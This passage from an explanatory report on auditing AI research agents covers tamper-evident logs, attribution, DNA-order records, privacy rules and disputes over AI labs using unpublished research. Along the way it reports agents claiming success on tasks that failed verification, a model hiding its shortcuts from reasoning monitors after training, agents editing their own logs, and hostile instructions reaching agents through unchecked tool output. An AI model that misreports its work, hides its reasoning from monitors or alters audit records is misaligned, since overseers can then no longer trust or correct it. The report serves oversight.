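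Keeping the test data away from the agents probably explains much of the difference between the pilot and the main study, since an agent can't tune a model to data it doesn't have. But the researchers also repaired the code and data splits, so the study does not separate the effects of these changes.

The procedure required each research agent to copy its own session log into the folder the auditor would read. An agent willing to falsify a score could also falsify that copy, so a laboratory should have the harness deliver the log instead.

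The agent's own summary is an even worse basis for an audit. Ding and colleagues cite an experiment in which an agent governed only by its prompt claimed success on all eight of its tasks, although none passed verification. Claimed and verified success matched only when the system required evidence before accepting a claim.

### Access to an answer and dependence on it

An agent that opens a forbidden answer file has broken a rule, but it might have solved the problem without the file. Luo and Peng (2026), in *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory*, designed an experiment to measure how much a result depends on such access. Language models answered multi-step questions about Wikipedia passages under three conditions: with only the permitted sources, with an added source containing the correct answer, and with an otherwise matching source containing a wrong answer. Comparing the last two conditions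 tests whether the models followed the supplied answer or merely reacted to an extra source.

On 135 questions, the three models scored 19.1 to 25.9 percentage points higher with the correct answer than with the wrong one. In another test, Luo and Peng split the answer between two sources, so that neither was enough alone. The two models tested still scored 11.8 and 14.6 points higher with the correct information, but a detector that looked for a single source covering both the question and the answer no longer worked, scoring 0.376 and 0.142, where 0.5 is chance.

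The models were small and are now old, and the results are averages, so they can't establish whether one particular answer depended on the source. But they explain why auditors and scientists need different follow-up work. The logged event of the agent opening the forbidden file may be enough for a safety verdict, but to find out whether the scientific result still holds, someone has to rerun the work without the file, ideally several times.

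### The limits of reasoning text

Reasoning text can give an auditor a lead, such as a remark about a weakness in the scoring script, but the lack of such a remark is much weaker evidence. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives a clear example from a small training run that was not part of any production model. A penalty meant to discourage shortcuts had accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too.

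*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes figures showing that terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning during training, while solution features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the total number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. An auditor who searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have concluded that the model's conduct was improving.

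In a comparable run where the penalty did not apply to the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. Penalizing the reasoning therefore probably caused the model to stop mentioning them in the other run, although the effect may be larger or smaller in other models. The same problem could arise if a developer trained an agent on its auditors' verdicts and the auditors relied heavily on reasoning text.

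Models also differ in how well they can control what they write. According to Cheng, Gemini 3.1 Pro still outperforms all current models on CoTControl, a benchmark of this ability. An auditor therefore can't assume that the text is a spontaneous account of the model's reasons, although a model that has this ability doesn't necessarily use it to hide anything.

Auditors should therefore judge an agent by its actions wherever possible. If the hospital's agent wrote that it would remove patients' names before exporting a file, the auditor should still inspect the exported file. If the file contains names, the export was a violation, though the stated plan may help explain the mistake.

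### Responsibility for an agent's acts

After finding a violation, the auditor has to trace it through the people and software involved. Nian and colleagues say the chain usually runs from the user to the agent, then to a skill (a packaged ability that the agent can load), a tool and an outside service. If the log records only the last agent's call, that agent looks like the source of the problem, even if another agent started the task and the system chose the skill at runtime.

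When several users share an agent, material saved for one user can affect another's task. Nian and colleagues cite work in which this happened without any attacker. In a research group, a filter saved for one study might silently change the next. The log therefore needs to record whose task each saved item came from.

Identifying the component that caused a violation does not show who should be held responsible. Pennock's view that scientists answer for the agents they use is a reasonable default, but others may share the responsibility. If the hospital's data manager approved a file that already contained names, the error was in the approval. If the agent added the names afterwards, the hospital should ask why the software allowed changes to an approved file. Comparing hashes would distinguish the two cases, but the hospital would still have to decide who should have prevented the violation.

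Weak security can make attribution unreliable, because an attacker may have caused an action logged under the agent's name. Nian and colleagues report a scan of six open-source agent projects, including OpenHands and SWE-agent, by a program that inspects code without running it. The scan produced 617 security findings, 269 of them rated critical. About 64% concerned tools that accept a model's output without checking it, which could let a hostile instruction run commands or send data out.

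The scanner's findings are warnings, not demonstrated attacks, and only 134 were in its highest confidence tier. Nian and colleagues treat them as indirect evidence about auditability because the scan did not test log quality. Several of the projects are research prototypes from 2023 and 2024. Still, the results are a good reason to inspect an agent's tools before relying on its log.

### Attribution without a log

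Sometimes an auditor has only the final text, perhaps because someone pasted it into an email or because several companies each hold part of the log. Nian and colleagues describe a method, implicit execution tracing, that can still recover some information about which agent wrote what. As each agent generates text, the software slightly shifts its word probabilities according to a secret key, which leaves a statistical pattern. An auditor with the register of keys can later check the text section by section to estimate which agent wrote each part and find where one agent took over from another.

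In tests with groups of four to six agents, the method attributed 82 to 87% of tokens correctly. It also recovered the order of the agents' passages well, scoring 0.91 to 0.95 for similarity. In a test that removed all agent identifiers, agent-level attribution was only 21.5 to 24.5% accurate, compared with 0 to 4.2% for the alternatives. Picking one of four to six agents at random would be right 17 to 25% of the time. Because the alternatives scored far below that, the measure is probably stricter than a simple choice between agents, but the method's accuracy in this test is still too low to assign blame.

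A watermark has to be added while the model is generating the text, and a laboratory that uses a commercial model usually can't change how that model selects words. Attributing text to an agent may help narrow an investigation, but it can't replace the log, because even perfect attribution would not show which files the agent opened or whether anyone approved an export.

### Records of DNA orders and remote experiments

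When an agent orders synthetic DNA, the provider keeps its own record, which an auditor can compare with the agent's log. In October 2023 guidance, the US Department of Health and Human Services recommended that providers check both the customer and the sequence, and keep the customer's details, the sequence, and the order and shipping information for at least eight years. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, sets the same period for its members.

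The 2023 guidance is voluntary. A 2024 White House framework required federally funded researchers to buy from providers that screen orders, but an executive order in May 2025 told officials to revise or replace it. The UK government's October 2024 screening guidance is also voluntary. The European Commission proposed binding requirements in December 2025 as part of its Biotech Act.

Remote laboratories, also called cloud laboratories, run experiments that customers submit over the internet. They normally need to record the customer's account, the protocol, the materials and the instrument data to do the work and bill for it. The US guidance covers the supply of synthetic DNA and RNA and the machines that make them, so it sets no equivalent rules for remote experiments. What these laboratories check and keep depends largely on their own policies and on any rules for the particular organism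 or chemical.

An agent's log could connect these separate records:

| Question | DNA provider | Remote laboratory | Agent's log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who made the request? | Account holder | Account holder | Agent, and the person it acted for |
| What did they request? | The sequence | The protocol and materials | Both, and where the agent got them |
| What was the purpose? | The customer's stated use, if the provider asked | Often only what the protocol implies | The original task and later instructions |
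| Who approved it? | Usually only the customer's account | Usually only the customer's account | The approver, and what they saw |
| What happened next? | Shipment | Experimental results | Later steps, if the same system recorded them |

The comparison works best if the log includes the provider's order number and a hash of the exact sequence. An invoice with no matching event would suggest that someone placed an order outside the logged system. A sequence that differs from the approved one would require immediate investigation, even if the provider's screening found nothing dangerous.

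However, an audit after delivery may come too late to prevent harm. Agents in most laboratories probably order DNA rarely enough that a qualified person could approve each order in advance. This would largely avoid the false alarms that come from screening thousands of runs, and each approval would be a clear event for a later auditor to check.

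## Protecting the log from alteration

An auditor who compares the hospital's export with its approval needs both entries to be unchanged since software wrote them, but they may have been altered. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, studied general-purpose agents that run on a user's own computer. Most kept a simple log file that a malicious tool could overwrite. In three of the four agents tested, someone who could only send the agent messages managed to tamper with its log.

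### Who might alter a log

An agent that can run code may be able to edit its own log, and it might do so without meaning to hide anything, for example by deleting old files to free up space. A malicious tool might remove the record of the data it stole. The researcher has a motive to delete events 14 and 22, because p = 0.03 would then look less like the best of several tries. The hospital, as operator, might change the time of an approval to make an unauthorised export look authorised.

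An alteration meant to interfere with one use of the log can also interfere with the other. If the hospital deleted a block of network records to hide a leak, it might also delete the only record of which version of a software library the agent had downloaded, and a scientist would then have trouble repeating the analysis.

### A separate writer

Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, points out that when an agent's own process writes its trace, the code that misbehaves also records the misbehaviour. The harness should therefore write the log under an account the agent can't use, preferably on another machine. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a permission system that keeps its log off the agent's computer. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) describes a similar system for agents on scientific supercomputers, in which probes in the operating system's kernel collect the evidence and a central service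 keeps the log.

These arrangements protect the log from the agent but not from an operator who controls both machines. Figuera proposes that each outside service the agent calls sign a receipt for what it received and returned. The service encrypts the receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it, then publishes it in a public log. For instance, a DNA provider's receipt would contain hashes of the order and the response, and neither the agent nor the laboratory could forge it.

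Services have to choose to issue such receipts, and by Figuera's account none did as of May 2026. Receipts would also help auditors more than scientists. The fit of specification 4 ran inside the hospital's own environment and called no outside service, so no one else could have signed a receipt for it.

### Hash chains and signatures

The simplest protection is append-only storage, which lets software add entries but not change or delete them. Linux can mark a file this way, but an administrator can usually remove the mark. A hash chain does not prevent changes either, but it makes many of them detectable. Each entry's hash depends on the entry and on the hash before it:

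h_i = H(h_(i−1) ‖ e_i).

Here e_i is the i-th event, H is a hash function such as SHA-256, ‖ joins two pieces of data, and h_0 is a fixed starting value. The software has to write every event in one standard format, because even reordering the fields would change the hash.

Suppose the hospital's log held only three events. With invented and shortened hashes, the chain would look like this:

| i | Event | Calculation | Stored hash |
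|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Event 14: specification 1, p = 0.41 | H(h_0 ‖ e_1) | h_1 = 5d20… |
| 2 | Event 22: specification 3, no solution | H(h_1 ‖ e_2) | h_2 = b81f… |
| 3 | Event 27: specification 4, p = 0.03 | H(h_2 ‖ e_3) | h_3 = 3ca7… |

If the researcher changes 0.41 to 0.04, recalculating h_1 no longer gives 5d20…, and the check fails. If the researcher also replaces the stored h_1, the check fails at h_2, which came from the old h_1. Deleting event 22 breaks the chain too, because h_3 depends on h_2. To hide any of these changes, the researcher has to recalculate every later hash.

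Anyone who controls the storage can easily edit a hash-chained log and recalculate its hashes. Nakrani (2026), in *AuditWeave*, measured 22 to 39 microseconds to add an event to a hash chain. At that speed, a laptop could rebuild a log of a few hundred events in about a hundredth of a second. Removing the newest entries requires no recalculation, since the remaining chain is still valid. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) reports a short test in which the software caught edited entries and forged signatures but missed deletions from the end, because nothing recorded how long the chain should be.

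Digital signatures make it harder to rebuild the chain of hashes. The recorder signs each hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A researcher without the private key can still cut off the end of the log but can't sign a rebuilt chain. Anyone who has the private key can sign one, so the key should not be stored on the agent's machine.

Another defence is to change the key after every entry and overwrite the old one. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) uses this method in Nitro, which protects operating-system records. An intruder who takes over the computer finds only the current key, which can't be used to forge the entries that recorded the break-in.

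Nian and colleagues grade a log's integrity as unprotected (0), append-only (1), hash-chained (2) or signed (3). The Aegis gate reaches level 3. The scale has no level for a copy kept outside the operator's control, so the operator could have rebuilt and re-signed even a level 3 log.

### Merkle trees and outside anchors

Checking a hash chain normally means going through the whole log. A Merkle tree lets someone check one event with very little data. The software hashes each event, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one hash, the root, is left. For four events with hashes a, b, c and d, the root is

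H(H(a ‖ b) ‖ H(c ‖ d)).

To prove that the third event is in the log, the hospital supplies the event, d and H(a ‖ b). A reviewer hashes the event to get c, combines it with d, combines the result with H(a ‖ b), and compares the answer with the root. Each level of the tree adds one hash to the proof. Since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, proving that one event is among a million takes about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256. A journal could check event 27 this way without receiving the rest of the log.

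The proof is reliable only if the reviewer's copy of the root is authentic. The laboratory should therefore give the latest root or chain hash to an outside party, a step called anchoring. If the hospital had sent h_3 to a journal just after event 27, neither the researcher nor the hospital could later change or drop any of the three events without producing a hash that differed from the journal's copy.

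Events logged since the last anchor are still exposed to alteration. In *No Decision Without a Record*, Shaw (2026) exported chains from a permission system for agents. Up to several hundred of the newest events in these chains had no signed checkpoint yet. The entire hospital run could fit in such a gap. A laboratory should therefore anchor its log after important events, such as an approval or an export, as well as on a schedule.

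An operator could also keep two versions of a log and anchor each with a different party. Seyedkazemi Ardebili explains that the designers of Certificate Transparency, which records the certificates that identify websites, recognised the danger of showing different users different versions but left the remedy to later work. One way to reduce this risk is to use a transparency log, a public Merkle tree that anyone can consult, and have independent witnesses sign each new root.

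### Missing and false entries

Hashing cannot reveal an event that nobody recorded. Shaw tested for such gaps in a service that decides whether an agent's tool calls may go ahead. The service normally saves each decision to a hash chain before answering. Shaw crashed, froze or cut off parts of the system in 13 ways, running each test five times, and did another five runs without a fault. The client kept its own list of the answers it received. Across 155,946 requests, every decision that reached the client was in the chain exactly once.

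Shaw then set the database to confirm each save before writing it to disk. Over five crashes, the database lost seven decisions that clients had already received, yet every chain still passed its checks. Only the client's list revealed the loss. An auditor likewise needs a second source, such as the instrument's own records or the model supplier's bill.

The normal setting produced the opposite problem. The service recorded 287 decisions that the client never received and 4,548 that arrived after its two-second deadline. In a laboratory, a record that the software allowed an injection would therefore not prove that the instrument performed the injection.

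Heavy load can also cause log entries to be lost. In stress tests by Zhao and colleagues, Nitro lost almost no entries, while other systems that record operating-system activity lost 31 to 98% of theirs.

A laboratory has to decide what happens when the recorder fails. Seyedkazemi Ardebili's NovaFabric never delays the agent but may drop events, while Shaw's service returns no answer. Blocking the action seems right for exports, purchases and instrument commands. When the agent is only reading a paper, letting it continue and marking the gap in the log is probably enough.

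A valid chain also doesn't show that an entry was true when the software wrote it. If a faulty sensor reported 37 °C for a sample at 60 °C, the chain would preserve the wrong temperature. Someone with the signing key can record a false approval, and Seyedkazemi Ardebili acknowledges that no later check would detect it. Protecting the log doesn't fill in missing fields either, such as the file hash that event 41 lacks.

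### Agent Flight Recorder

In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tested how much each layer of protection contributes. Their system records each action in eight fields, including the proposed action, any approval, what ran and what changed. It links the events in a hash chain and builds a Merkle tree for every 100. It then puts a hash based on each tree's root on a public blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers maintain.

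The researchers generated an artificial log of 10,000 events and tampered with it at ten positions, including the last two:

| Tampering | Plain log | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle trees | With blockchain anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited event | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleted event | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reordered events | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Alternative version of the log | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

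The hash chain missed edits and deletions only at the final event, because there was no later event to reveal the change. The first three rows describe fairly careless tampering that left the later hashes unchanged. The last row is closest to what a dishonest operator would do, which is to write a second, internally consistent history, and only the anchor detected it.

The system also made events easier to find. In a test with a planted attack, a text search of the plain log for safety checks returned 79 entries, only one of which was relevant. A search of the labelled fields returned only the relevant one. This benefit came from the labelled fields, so a laboratory could have it without cryptography or a blockchain.

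### Measured costs

Published measurements cover different amounts of work, so they do not rank the systems:

| Source | Test | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Nakrani | 10,000 events in a hash chain, on one processor core | 22 microseconds per event, against 0.24 for adding to an unprotected list |
| Bindschaedler and colleagues | 10,000 artificial events, 30 runs, all layers | Median 47.6 microseconds, against 20.3 for a plain log |
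| *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* | 5,000 runs on a laptop, all checks for one tool call | Average 174 microseconds |
| Figuera | Batches of 1,000 receipts on a laptop, with a simulated public log | Median 450 microseconds to create a receipt |
| Nian and colleagues (Aegis) | 1,000 consecutive tool calls | Median 8.3 milliseconds, with 99% under 23.1 |

Bindschaedler and colleagues' system adds about 27 microseconds per event to plain logging. They say it adds about 48, but that figure is the total time per event. On 38 events from a real coding agent, the system added about 14 microseconds per event.

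The Aegis figure is much higher because it covers the whole gating process, which includes extracting the text of the call, sending it to the gate, classifying the risk and applying the policy, as well as logging. Even so, 8.3 milliseconds for each of the dye campaign's 465 tool calls would add up to less than four seconds.

Signing a record takes longer than hashing it. *Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI* (2026) reports 23 microseconds to sign a short message and 67 to check the signature. Waiting for a disk to save the record can take longer still. In Shaw's tests on one laptop, saving the event took about 45% of the server's time per decision at low load. A single chain could sustain a median of 58.5 decisions per second while answering 99% of requests within half a second.

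One research agent would never approach that limit, but 1,000 agents each making a call every ten seconds would exceed it. Giving each run its own chain would help, since Shaw found that four chains together handled about 3.1 times as many decisions as one.

Protecting every operating-system event is more demanding. Zhao and colleagues found that QuickLog2, an earlier system, used between 16% and 895% as much processor time as the programs it was recording. Their own system, Nitro, performed 2 to 10 times better than existing systems in realistic tests.

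### Blockchains and transparency logs

The main argument for a blockchain is that two organisations in a dispute need not have agreed beforehand on whom to trust, whereas with a transparency log or a timestamping service they have to accept a particular log or authority. Anchoring is also cheap on some blockchains. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured the computation needed for 100 anchors on a test network and estimated that anchoring 100,000 events, in groups of 100, would cost $2.30 on a low-cost network built on Ethereum and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. Both estimates depend on assumed fees and an assumed price for Ethereum's currency.

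A blockchain still requires prior arrangements. A verifier has to know which blockchain account belongs to the laboratory, and someone has to keep the events themselves, since the blockchain holds only hashes and a hash can't restore a lost file. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that a hash chain in write-once storage is enough for internal audits, and that a transparency log or timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler when the parties have already agreed on an auditor. They describe the blockchain as the only configuration they evaluated that allows neutral verification, but they did not test these alternatives.

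A transparency log is probably the better choice for most laboratories, because they already deal with a journal, funder or regulator that could name an acceptable one. A blockchain makes more sense when, for example, agents from two companies work together and the companies might later disagree about who authorised an experiment.

### Timestamps for laboratory notebooks

Scientists usually protected paper notebooks from alteration by writing on bound, numbered pages and having a colleague sign and date them. For an electronic notebook, the laboratory can send a hash of the day's file to a timestamping authority, which adds the time and signs the result without seeing the notebook. *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) traces timestamping with linked hashes and Merkle trees to work published in 1991 and 1993.

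A trusted timestamp proves that a file existed by a certain time and has not changed since, which is often enough to show who had an idea first. The timestamp does not establish the order of the entries within the file, or how long before the timestamp the agent wrote them. An agent can write hundreds of entries between two daily timestamps, so its log also needs a hash chain, with the timestamp applied to the latest hash. NovaFabric combines a signature, a trusted timestamp and a Merkle log.

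The outside time also helps if someone steals a signing key, because the thief can put any date in an entry. Figuera therefore proposes judging each receipt by when the public log accepted it. Only receipts accepted before the key was revoked remain valid. A forgery made between the theft and the revocation would still pass.

Neither a notebook timestamp nor an anchored chain prevents a researcher from anchoring the logs of many runs and submitting only the best one. If the laboratory had to register each run with the outside party before starting it, the journal could ask about the runs that were not submitted, but it still would not learn about a run on an unregistered computer.

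## Privacy, confidentiality and hazardous content

A log that nobody can edit without detection also keeps data that should never have been recorded. For example, the hospital's agent might print ten rows of discharges.csv to check the column names. The harness saves the rows as a tool result and adds them to the context. If it also saves the full prompt of every later model call, the same ten patients' data may appear in the log dozens of times.

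### What a complete log collects

An agent's log combines material that an institution would normally keep separate. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* cites a count of 177,436 agent tools in public repositories. Such tools can query databases, control browsers and send messages, and whatever they return can end up in the log. An agent that searches a researcher's mailbox for a protocol might also retrieve a manuscript that the researcher is reviewing in confidence, or a message about an illness from a colleague who may not know that the log exists.

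Commands sometimes contain passwords or access keys, which anyone who reads the log could use. Prompts contain unpublished ideas, often with the researcher's view of which ones are promising. A refused request for a toxic compound shows what someone wanted to make, and a reader could learn what to avoid from a series of failed attempts at a hazardous procedure.

Harmless entries can also be revealing in combination. The hospital removed the names from discharges.csv, but the researcher might write a prompt about the man who came back twice in March after a hip operation. Anyone who worked on that ward could probably find his row.

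### Open and restricted logs

Open logs help reproducibility because nobody can predict who will find a mistake. The statistician who doubts the readmission result may be a stranger to the hospital, or a rival its researchers would not have chosen to check their work. A safety audit can work with far fewer readers, because one competent person with full access and a duty of confidentiality can determine whether the agent broke a rule, provided the hospital doesn't pick someone who will overlook problems.

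Companies and laboratories often release very little. The X-ray team published only a sanitised excerpt of its transcripts. In October 2026, OpenAI released results on 372 of the about 4,000 open mathematical problems it had given its model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that only ten came with the prompts and a condensed summary of the model's attempts. Of the 372, 42% had a complete proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Readers can check those proofs without a log, although as of 10 October nobody had confirmed that the formal problem statements matched the original problems. They would need a log to learn how the model found a proof or how much people had helped. The hospital's odds ratio has no such independent check, so restricting its log does more damage.

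### Remedies and their costs

Most ways of protecting a log's contents cost reproducibility more than they cost an audit:

| Remedy | Example from the hospital | Cost to reproducibility | Cost to a safety audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving out payloads | Log the reading of a file but not its rows | Nobody can rerun the analysis from the log | The auditor sees the access but not what the file contained |
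| Redaction | Black out a doctor's name in a prompt | Small, unless the missing words affected the result | The missing words may include a hostile instruction |
| Pseudonyms | Replace a patient's number with P0412 | Usually small | Someone has to keep the key to the real identities |
| Tiered access | Publish the code, and show the full log only to auditors | Outsiders have to apply for the rest | Small |
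| Audit in a secure environment | Let the statistician work on the hospital's computers | Slower, and open only to approved people | Mainly time |
| Salted hash | Store a fingerprint of a value instead of the value | A scientist can confirm a value but not recover it | The auditor needs the salt and the original value |

Leaving a file out of an exported log may not remove its contents, because the log may contain several copies. Before an export, the workbench in *AIPOCH Open-Science* lists the later files, reviews and computations that depend on each file the user wants to withhold. Its check for remaining copies finds only exact ones, so it would find a second copy of discharges.csv but not ten rows printed from it. The developers don't offer the check as a general guarantee against disclosure.

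Redaction works well for passwords. The harness can replace each one with a label before writing the event to the log. Another laboratory would need its own password, and an auditor needs to know only which account the agent used. If other people have already copied a log containing a password, the original laboratory should change the password as well as delete it from the log.

Redacting prompts is riskier because it can make the run harder to reproduce. A replay system such as ActiveGraph finds each saved response by the hash of the original request, so changing one name in a prompt breaks the match. A fresh agent may also respond differently to the redacted text. The hospital should keep the original log under restricted access and treat the redacted log as a copy for readers.

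Removing a node from a provenance graph can also break the path from a result to its data, as would happen if the hospital deleted the script between discharges.csv and the odds ratio. Drawing a direct link between the two would suggest a dependence that nobody recorded. It is safer to keep the node and hide its contents.

Pseudonyms have to be consistent across the log. If one patient is P0412 in event 8 and P0977 in event 14, a reader can't tell that both entries concern the same person. But consistency also makes the patient easier to identify, since every entry adds another detail. For staff, the auditor needs the key that links pseudonyms to names, to establish who is responsible for an export.

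With tiered access, the hospital might publish the code and a short decision record, show journal reviewers the full sequence of events with patient data hidden, and reserve everything else for auditors. The software should record each time someone opens a restricted entry, so that the hospital can later show who read it.

A secure environment lets readers analyse the data without taking a copy away. The statistician could rerun specification 4 on the hospital's computers and leave with only the new odds ratio, once the data manager had checked that it revealed nothing about individuals. This is a real test of the result, but only people the hospital approves can run it. RO-Crate has an extension for such work, based on the Five Safes, a framework that considers the project, the people, the setting, the data and the outputs. The AIPOCH developers note that the extension records the assessments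 and disclosure checks, so an auditor has evidence of them.

### Salted hashes

Replacing sensitive data with a hash does not protect it if the original value is easy to guess. Although nobody can run the calculation backwards, someone can hash likely values and check whether any of the results match.

Suppose discharges.csv did contain dates of birth, and the agent printed one, 14 March 1951, while investigating a record with an impossible age. The harness replaces the date in the log with its hash, H(1951-03-14) = a90c…. A reader can recover the date by hashing all 36,525 dates of the past century until one matches. Even at 22 microseconds per date, the time Nakrani measured for adding an event to a hash chain, trying them all takes 0.8 seconds. Trying all ten million seven-digit patient numbers would take less than four minutes.

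The remedy is to add a salt, a long random value, before hashing:

c = H(r ‖ v).

Here v is the date, r is the salt and c is the hash that goes into the log. If r has 128 random bits, it has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, so the reader can no longer test a guess at the date. An auditor who receives both r and v can recalculate c and confirm that the agent printed that date.

The hospital has to keep the salt secret and store it apart from the log. If the salt were stored beside the hash, a reader could add it to each of the 36,525 dates and search again. Password systems often store the two together, but there the salt only has to make it harder to attack many accounts at once. Each value also needs its own salt. With a shared salt, two patients born on the same day would have the same hash, and anyone who received the salt to check one date could work out all the others.

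If the data manager hashed the approved and exported versions of results.csv with different salts, the hashes would differ even if the files were identical. The data manager could instead use one secret salt for both, so that an auditor could check whether the files matched without opening either. A scientist who later obtained the file lawfully could use the same salt to confirm that it was the right version.

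An ordinary hash is usually safe for a large file, since nobody can guess all 12,480 rows. But a reader who already knows nearly all of the file may be able to work out the rest. For example, someone who has every entry except whether one patient returned to hospital could hash the file with each possible answer and see which version gives 7c1e….

### Data protection under the GDPR

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about identifiable people, so a log may contain personal data about the researcher who wrote the prompts and the manager who approved the export, as well as the patients. If a hospital replaces names with pseudonyms but holds the key, the GDPR still applies to its data. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in September 2025 that the regulation's application to other recipients depends on whether they could reasonably identify the people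 concerned.

Under purpose limitation, an organisation may collect personal data only for specified purposes and may not reuse it in incompatible ways. The GDPR treats scientific research as compatible with the original purpose if suitable safeguards are in place, so a hospital may be able to study records it collected for treatment. It still needs a legal basis, and health data needs an additional one. A safety audit may not count as scientific research, so the hospital should name auditing as a purpose before it starts logging. It also should not assume it may later use the same log to compare how fast its researchers work.

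Minimisation means that the hospital may use only the personal data necessary for each purpose, which counts against saving everything in case it becomes useful. To check event 8, an auditor needs the file's name and hash, the time and the permissions, but not the patients' ages. Someone repeating the analysis needs the ages, but the hospital can keep them once, in the protected data file, instead of copying them into the log. Using a single log for both purposes is easier to justify if the log points to sensitive data instead of containing it.

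People can ask an organisation to erase their data in certain circumstances, such as when it no longer needs the data or when they withdraw the consent it relied on. An exception covers research that erasure would probably make impossible or seriously impair. Removing one of 12,480 patients might change the odds ratio only in the fourth decimal place, so the hospital could not assume that the exception applied. It could argue that an exact rerun needs the original file, but it would have to explain why an exact rerun mattered enough to justify keeping the patient's data. The exceptions for legal duties to keep data and for the defence of legal claims are more likely to apply to audit records.

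National or EU law may limit people's rights to see their data, correct it or object to its use in research if those rights would seriously impair the research. These limits differ between countries, so a log shared by laboratories in France and Germany may need two sets of rules.

Deleting an event from a tamper-evident log breaks the hash chain. The hospital can still erase patient data if it puts only a salted hash of each sensitive payload into the chain and keeps the payload and salt elsewhere. If it later deletes both, including any backups, the chain still passes its checks, and the remaining hash reveals practically nothing about the patient. The hospital has to design the log this way from the start, because converting a chain built on the payloads themselves means rebuilding it.

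### Transcripts held by AI companies

The hospital's agent has no internet access, but unless the hospital runs the model itself, the harness sends the context to a supplier with each model call, and the supplier may keep it for a time. Under the GDPR, a supplier that handles personal data only on the hospital's instructions needs a contract that limits how it handles the data. A supplier that uses the data for its own purposes needs its own legal basis. These rules cover only personal data, so they give no comparable protection to an unpublished proof.

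Two disputes in September 2026 concerned such unpublished work. OpenAI announced that its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. The agents' proof covers a fluid with a smooth outside force acting on it. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had been working on closely related problems with Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee. Buckmaster describes the collaboration as purely personal. The two had put their drafts into OpenAI's Codex throughout the project.

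Smithsonian Magazine's *AI May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* quotes Buckmaster's account of a conversation with OpenAI employees. Buckmaster asked whether the model had trained on those sessions or had access to them. The employees replied that the model did not look up user data, but did not answer when Buckmaster asked again about training. Buckmaster was also suspicious that OpenAI had solved the version with an outside force, because almost nobody else was pursuing that route. Buckmaster does not claim to know whether OpenAI used the drafts, and has not accused anyone of taking them.

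OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives the company's account. OpenAI started work on the problem on 1 September after hearing a rumour that two famous problems had been solved. It later connected the rumour to Buckmaster and Alpöge. It gave all four versions of the problem, two with an outside force and two without, to separate groups of agents. The successful group had about 10,000 agents and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. OpenAI states that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its public release, and that the proofs differ significantly. It acknowledged that the pair were first to a related result about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, and offered to show them its prompts.

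OpenAI at first considered it unlikely, but possible, that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped to improve its models. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*, summarized the company's position more simply as a denial of any ties to other research. OpenAI later told Australia's ABC that Buckmaster's Codex prompts "over the last two months" could not have influenced the system, including through training. In a post on a social network for mathematicians, theHigherGeometer (2026) asked about the earlier prompts, and why OpenAI could now rule out something it could not rule out before. The pair had been working on the project for most of a year, though the two months probably include their breakthrough on the Euler equations in mid-August.

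De-identification also protects a patient much better than it protects a mathematician, because removing Buckmaster's name from a draft would leave the valuable part, the idea, intact.

The other dispute concerned biology. On 23 September, Anthropic credited about 950 Claude agents with discovering a new enzyme system in bacteriophages, the viruses that attack bacteria. Its layout resembles that of CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists adapted for gene editing. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) quotes the company's claim that Claude worked "with only high-level direction from our scientists" and reports that a Copenhagen biologist's team had been studying the same enzymes for four years.

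That team had shared its unpublished research with Claude. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called Anthropic's result essentially the same finding as the team's (Hunt, 2026, *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*). He did not allege deliberate copying but thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on user transcripts and that its biology team could not access them (The Irish Times, 2026, *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*).

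Similar results do not prove copying, because several groups often approach the same discovery at once. The companies' denials are hard to check because the companies hold nearly all the relevant records. An investigator could use the action log of the discovery run to check whether people steered the agents and whether the agents opened a customer's files. To find out whether an employee had read the transcripts, the investigator would need the access records of the company's customer database. Finding out what the model had learned in training would also require a record of the training data. OpenAI was still training its model while the agents worked, and switched them to a newer version during the run.

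OpenAI's offer to show its prompts would help answer the question about human guidance but not the one about training. Publishing all the records would expose other customers, so the best way to resolve such a dispute seems to be to let an independent auditor, bound by confidentiality, examine them. Scientists could then read the auditor's findings without seeing anyone's transcripts.

Researchers can also protect themselves beforehand by running an open-weight model on their own computers or insisting on a contract that forbids training on their work. They can timestamp a hash of each draft to show that they had it by that date, though this can't prove that someone else copied the idea. If they hash only a short conclusion, such as "the equations can break down", they need to add a salt (random data) first, because otherwise someone could hash both possible answers and see which one matches.

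### Findings restricted for security

Some research can't be repeated without information that is hazardous to share. If a log contains instructions for making a dangerous pathogen, removing names doesn't make the log safer, and removing the instructions makes the experiment impossible to reproduce.

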